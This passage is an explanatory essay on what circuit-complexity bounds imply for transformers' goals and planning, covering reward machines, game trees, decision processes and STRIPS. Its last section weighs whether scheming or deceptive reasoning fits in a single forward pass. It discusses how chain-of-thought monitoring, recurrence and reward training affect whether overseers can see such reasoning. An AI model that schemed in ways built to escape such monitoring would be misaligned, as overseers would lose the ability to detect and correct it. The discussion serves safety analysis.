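| A tour of 1,000 cities below a given length | A list of distances and a number | Adding up 1,000 distances, which is in TC0 | NP-complete |
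| The ball at place 1 after a list of swaps | One sentence | Outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Easy for anyone who can see the ball and makes the last swap |
| A zero hash of the universe | One sentence | Impossible in practice | No known method |

The TC0 theorem doesn't limit which goals can be described to a model. A sentence stating the goal can be in the prompt, or training can store the same information in the weights, and the only limit is the available space. If we count all possible goals, that limit does rule out most of them. For example, if a goal is a list of acceptable outcomes and each outcome consists of 44 yes-or-no facts, a model with a trillion 16-bit weights can't store most goals, but neither can any other memory of that size, whatever its depth.

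The cups example shows that judging whether a list of swaps meets the goal can be harder than choosing a list that does. If the ball starts at place 1 and you control all the swaps, you can meet the goal by making none, even if you couldn't judge whether someone else's list meets it.

### Goals in temporal logic

Many goals concern the order of events, and linear temporal logic is a common way to write them. It adds two operators, "since" and "until", to AND, OR and NOT. "P since Q" is true at a given moment if Q was true at some earlier moment and P has been true at every moment in between.

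Suppose a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any of the decorations on the floor. At each moment it picks up coffee (c), reaches the office (o), steps on a decoration (d) or does none of these (n). At the last moment of a history, the goal is

$$o\ \wedge\ (\text{true since } c)\ \wedge\ \neg(\text{true since } d).$$

The goal is met when the robot is at the office, picked up coffee earlier, and has never stepped on a decoration. The history "ncno" satisfies the goal and "ncdo" doesn't.

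Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved that masked hard-attention transformers without positional encodings recognize exactly the sets of histories that this logic can define. To evaluate "P since Q", a head finds the most recent earlier moment at which Q was true or P was false. The formula is true if there is such a moment and Q was true then. Otherwise it is false. Each further level of nesting of "since" takes one more layer.

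The theorem is about formal languages, so reading its formulas as goals is an interpretation. This interpretation is natural because researchers already use the same logic to specify tasks for software agents, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) mention in *Reward Machines*.

Depth limits these goals too. Suppose the goal is to succeed $k$ days in a row at some point, ignoring days off. Yang and colleagues show that if attention heads look only backward and choose the most recent of the best matches, $k$ layers are enough to check this and $k-1$ aren't. With 80 layers, such a model can detect a streak of 80 successes but not one of 81. A model that can count needs only a few layers for a streak of any length, because it can subtract the number of successes before the last failure from the number so far.

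Other goals, such as pressing a switch an even number of times, can't be expressed in the logic. Suitable positional encodings let these models recognize every finite-state goal in AC0, but the switch goal is not in AC0. Deployed models also let each position attend to itself. A hard-attention model that does this without positional encodings can't distinguish one knock on a door from two in a row.

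Yang and colleagues point out that none of this applies to softmax attention. A softmax model can count, so it can judge at least some goals that the logic can't express. Their theorem is most useful for showing that even a model whose heads each attend to one position can judge goals made of sequences, conditions and prohibitions over a history of any length.

### A goal made from the cups

Toro Icarte and colleagues specify goals with finite-state machines, which they call reward machines. A reward machine reads the events at each step, updates its state and determines the agent's reward. For the coffee task, the machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and changes state when the robot picks up coffee. It then gives a reward of 1 if the robot reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration, the task ends without a reward.

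A reward machine needs one state to express a goal that depends only on the present step. With more states, the reward can also depend on the past, as long as a finite-state machine can track the relevant history. A reward machine can't express a goal that needs an unlimited counter, such as ending with more successes than failures. Comparing the two counts is in TC0, so fixed-depth transformers can evaluate some goals that no reward machine can express.

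The cup game, by contrast, gives a goal that is easy to define but hard to judge. Its machine has five states, one for each place the ball could be. Ten swaps are possible, so the machine's table has 50 rows. When the game ends, the machine gives a reward of 1 if the ball is at place 1. This definition fits on a page, but deciding from a written list of swaps whether the goal is met is NC1-complete. Unless TC0 = NC1, every fixed-depth transformer gives the wrong answer for some lists in one pass. Toro Icarte and colleagues don't discuss circuit classes, so this example is an inference from their definition and Barrington's theorem.

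A player in a shell game has something close to such a goal. So does a warehouse manager with five sealed containers, a log of every exchange and a customer waiting at gate 1, but the manager can walk to gate 1 and read the label. The goal is hard to judge only if someone cares about the present state and has no evidence of it except a list of changes. That can happen when a programmer wants a variable to end with a certain value and has only the program's text, though the programmer would normally run the program.

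### Choosing moves in a game

In a two-player game, you can force a win if at least one of your moves leaves you winning after every possible reply. Your turns therefore work like OR gates and your opponent's turns like AND gates, so a complete tree of moves is a true-false formula. Suppose each player has one turn with two options. Your first option wins or loses depending on the reply, and your second wins either way. The formula is

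$$(1 \wedge 0) \vee (1 \wedge 1),$$

which is true because of the second option.

Buss proved in *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME* (1987) that evaluating such formulas is NC1-complete. His later paper, *Algorithms for Boolean formula evaluation and for tree-contraction* (1993), implies that the problem remains NC1-complete for balanced formulas with only AND and OR, the kind that game trees produce. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can pick a winning move in one pass for every game tree it is given.

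The difficulty comes only from looking further ahead. For a fixed number of turns, the tree is a circuit with one level of gates per turn, and evaluating it is in AC0 however many moves each player has. Looking four turns ahead with 30 moves per turn gives 810,000 final positions but needs only four levels of gates. A transformer that can score positions could in principle evaluate this tree in one pass, if it were wide enough or had enough padding tokens.

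### Choosing actions when chance plays a part

A Markov decision process describes an agent's choices in an uncertain world. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards. A policy assigns an action to every situation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy is P-complete. This holds whether the agent plans for a fixed number of steps, gives later rewards less weight, or maximizes its long-run average reward.

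You can see why by turning a circuit into a game of chance. Any circuit can be rewritten so that NOT gates appear only at the inputs, and each remaining gate then becomes a situation in the game. You start at the output gate. At an OR gate, you choose which of its two inputs to visit next, and at an AND gate, you flip a coin to pick one. You win if you arrive at an input that is 1. You can win with certainty exactly when the circuit outputs 1, because at every AND gate you reach, you must be able to win whichever way the coin lands. A method for finding the best policy can therefore compute the output of any circuit.

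When outcomes don't depend on chance, the same problems have very fast parallel algorithms. They still include finding a route through one-way streets, so they lie outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NL. If the agent can't fully observe its situation, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and it contains both P and NP.

The complexity of a finite-horizon Markov decision process problem depends greatly on the type of policy and how the process is written down. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) classifies many versions, with complexity ranging from NL and similar classes to exponential space.

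### Planning from a list of rules

STRIPS, an early language for planning problems, describes a situation as a set of true-or-false facts, such as "the door is open". Each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects that make certain facts true or false. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete in general, though some restrictions on conditions and effects make it tractable. Fifty facts allow about $10^{15}$ situations, and the shortest plan may pass through nearly all of them.

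This gives a limit on transformers that doesn't depend on any conjecture. Logarithmic memory is enough to solve any problem in uniform TC0, and a classical theorem shows that strictly more problems can be solved with polynomial memory than with logarithmic memory. So no single fixed-depth transformer can decide in one pass, for STRIPS problems of every size, whether a plan exists. This conclusion follows from Bylander's theorem and the upper bound for transformers, though Bylander didn't draw it.

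| Task, for inputs of every size | Complete for | In one pass | With a polynomially long chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a given game tree | NC1 | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Possible |
| Finding the best policy for a given decision process | P | Impossible if TC0 ≠ P | Possible |
| Deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists | PSPACE | Impossible | Impossible if P ≠ PSPACE |

### Why a hard computation doesn't rule out a goal

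These results would rule out a transformer having a goal only if having that goal required making the right choice in every case. By that standard, no chess player would have the goal of winning, because nobody always finds the best move. People also make plans, even though probably no physical machine can solve every large STRIPS planning problem.

A near-best policy can also be much easier to find than the best one. In the game of chance built from a circuit, a single bad input behind a chain of 1,000 AND gates lowers your chance of winning by one part in $2^{1000}$. Only the best policy has to avoid this loss. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* gives a method that finds near-best policies in time that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps and with the accuracy.

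That result concerns running time, but a standard calculation gives a similar one for circuit depth. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1 and each step counts 10% less than the one before, so that the highest possible total is 10. Start with an estimated value of $V(s)=0$ for every situation $s$ and repeatedly apply

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + 0.9\,V(s')\big).$$

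Each round sets the value of a situation to that of its best action, counting both the immediate reward and the estimated value of what comes next. After 72 rounds, choosing the action that looks best by these estimates in each situation gives a policy within 0.1 of the best possible total. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of situations. Each round uses only multiplications, sums and comparisons, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. For a fixed discount and a fixed error, finding a near-best policy is therefore in TC0.

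A constant number of rounds can still be large. Even at one layer per round, 72 rounds would take up most of an 80-layer model. If each step counted only 1% less than the one before, this method would need 985 rounds to reach the same 1% accuracy. An agent that plans this way in a single pass therefore needs more depth the more it cares about the distant future.

Training can also do the hard computation in advance. Finding the best policy is P-complete when the decision process is part of the input, but an agent that always works in the same building only needs the finished policy, which is a table. With 10,000 locations and two states for the coffee machine, the table has 20,000 rows, and one lookup gives the next action. Filling in the table may have taken the developer months of computing time, and the result doesn't cover new buildings.

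The model doesn't have to judge its own success during training either, because a separate program computes the reward. For the cups goal, that program can follow the swaps one at a time. *General purpose intelligence* describes a similar division inside a single AI. One part, which doesn't need to be particularly intelligent, only measures progress toward the goal and punishes the rest of the system when there is none.

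The environment can also store information about the past. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that if the agent sees both its surroundings and the reward machine's current state, the task becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Each policy's expected reward is the same as in the original task. For the cups goal, the agent would see where the ball is and wouldn't need the list of swaps. Real surroundings often provide this information without a reward machine. For example, an agent that can lift the cups can find the ball without remembering the swaps.

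Agents built from language models also run many passes, and with a chain of thought they can follow the cups through a list of any length.

The objection still applies in a narrow set of cases, where the agent must act in one pass, the present state is hidden, the evidence is a long list of changes, and the right action depends on the whole list. Such an agent may have to guess, and it might then make the same choices as an agent without the goal.

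A transformer that can't track the ball may still have the goal of finding it. A gambler who has lost track of the ball still wants to find it, and would lift the right cup if someone pointed it out. If a goal is a tendency to do what serves it whenever the agent can tell what that is, the transformer can have the goal too. If a goal has to guide the particular choice, as Bostrom's remark about integration might suggest, the transformer has the goal on shorter lists but lacks it on lists too long for it to track. Choosing between these definitions is a judgment about what "goal" means, which no theorem settles. Under either definition, the bounds limit how well a transformer can pursue the cups goal in certain situations, but they don't identify a goal that it can't have at all.

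### Whether strategic reasoning fits in one pass

Some researchers instead argue from the bounds that elaborate strategic or deceptive reasoning is too long for one forward pass, so a model has to write it down, where people can read it. This argument concerns the length of the reasoning, whatever goal it serves.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis as evidence that low-depth circuits can't plan well in Markov decision processes. They think this suggests that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

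*Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024) quotes a commenter called Bogdan, who makes a less formal version of the argument. He expects developers to keep using parallel architectures because they are efficient to train, and such architectures are probably weak in a single pass. Chains of thought make up for this weakness in research tasks, so a model could be about as good as a person at AI alignment research while its forward pass remains fairly weak.

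Bogdan compares such a model to people who do nearly all their conscious thinking in an inner monologue. They could be great researchers but terrible schemers if they had to scheme without that monologue. Scheming here means pretending to share the developers' aims in order to achieve something else. sevdeawesome adds that if models are like this, overseers have a large advantage, because they can see what information a model bases its decisions on.

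The argument is most convincing for long plans that depend on details the model has only just received. The model can't have learned the answer in training, and working it out may take many steps in sequence. If each step needs the full result of the one before, as with the cups, extra width is a poor substitute for depth.

But the theorem about decision processes supports less than this. It concerns the best policy for processes of unlimited size, while a deceptive strategy only has to be good enough in one situation. The step from P-completeness to strategic reasoning is an inference, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues word it cautiously. Multiplication is in TC0, so the bounds don't rule out multiplying two long numbers in one pass. This defeats the common argument that a model can't plan a deception because it can't even do that multiplication.

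The reasoning may also be short, since it takes only a few steps to conclude that honesty now would prevent some later gain. A model probably already has to compute something similar to predict what a lying character in a story will say next. sevdeawesome cites research from before mid-2024 in which larger models were hardly better at combining facts they had learned separately in training. Subramani's test of GPT-6 Astra weakens that evidence, though nobody knows how well his result carries over from factual questions to strategy.

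Training can store the conclusion of a longer argument too. If misleading answers earned a higher reward in some kind of situation, training could produce a model that gives such answers in that situation without repeating any reasoning. The model would only have to recognize the situation, which it can often do in one pass. But a model doesn't automatically remember in one training episode what it worked out in another, and training strengthens a computation only if it helps with the predictions or rewards being trained on. Whether training stores the conclusion therefore depends on the training data and the rewards, which circuit complexity doesn't cover.

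Recurrence also weakens the argument, because it adds steps between written tokens. Bogdan concedes that developers might later replace chains of thought with less transparent recurrence. A model's opaque serial depth would then grow with the number of unwritten steps. Researchers would have to recheck any conclusion drawn from the depth of today's models for each new architecture.

Real networks may also do less than their depth allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that practice is often far less efficient than the theoretical optimum. A trained model might therefore need to write out steps for a plan that could in theory fit into 80 layers. This strengthens the case for monitoring, but the argument rests on how training works, not on a theorem.

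Even when a model has to reason through text, the text may explain little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a written token as a snapshot of part of the computation, which can be far from explaining the method behind it. They expect chains of thought to be fairly readable for now, because models first learn to write by imitating people. But they warn that the text could become less readable if developers expand training that rewards only correct answers much further, since that training gives the text a purpose other than imitation.
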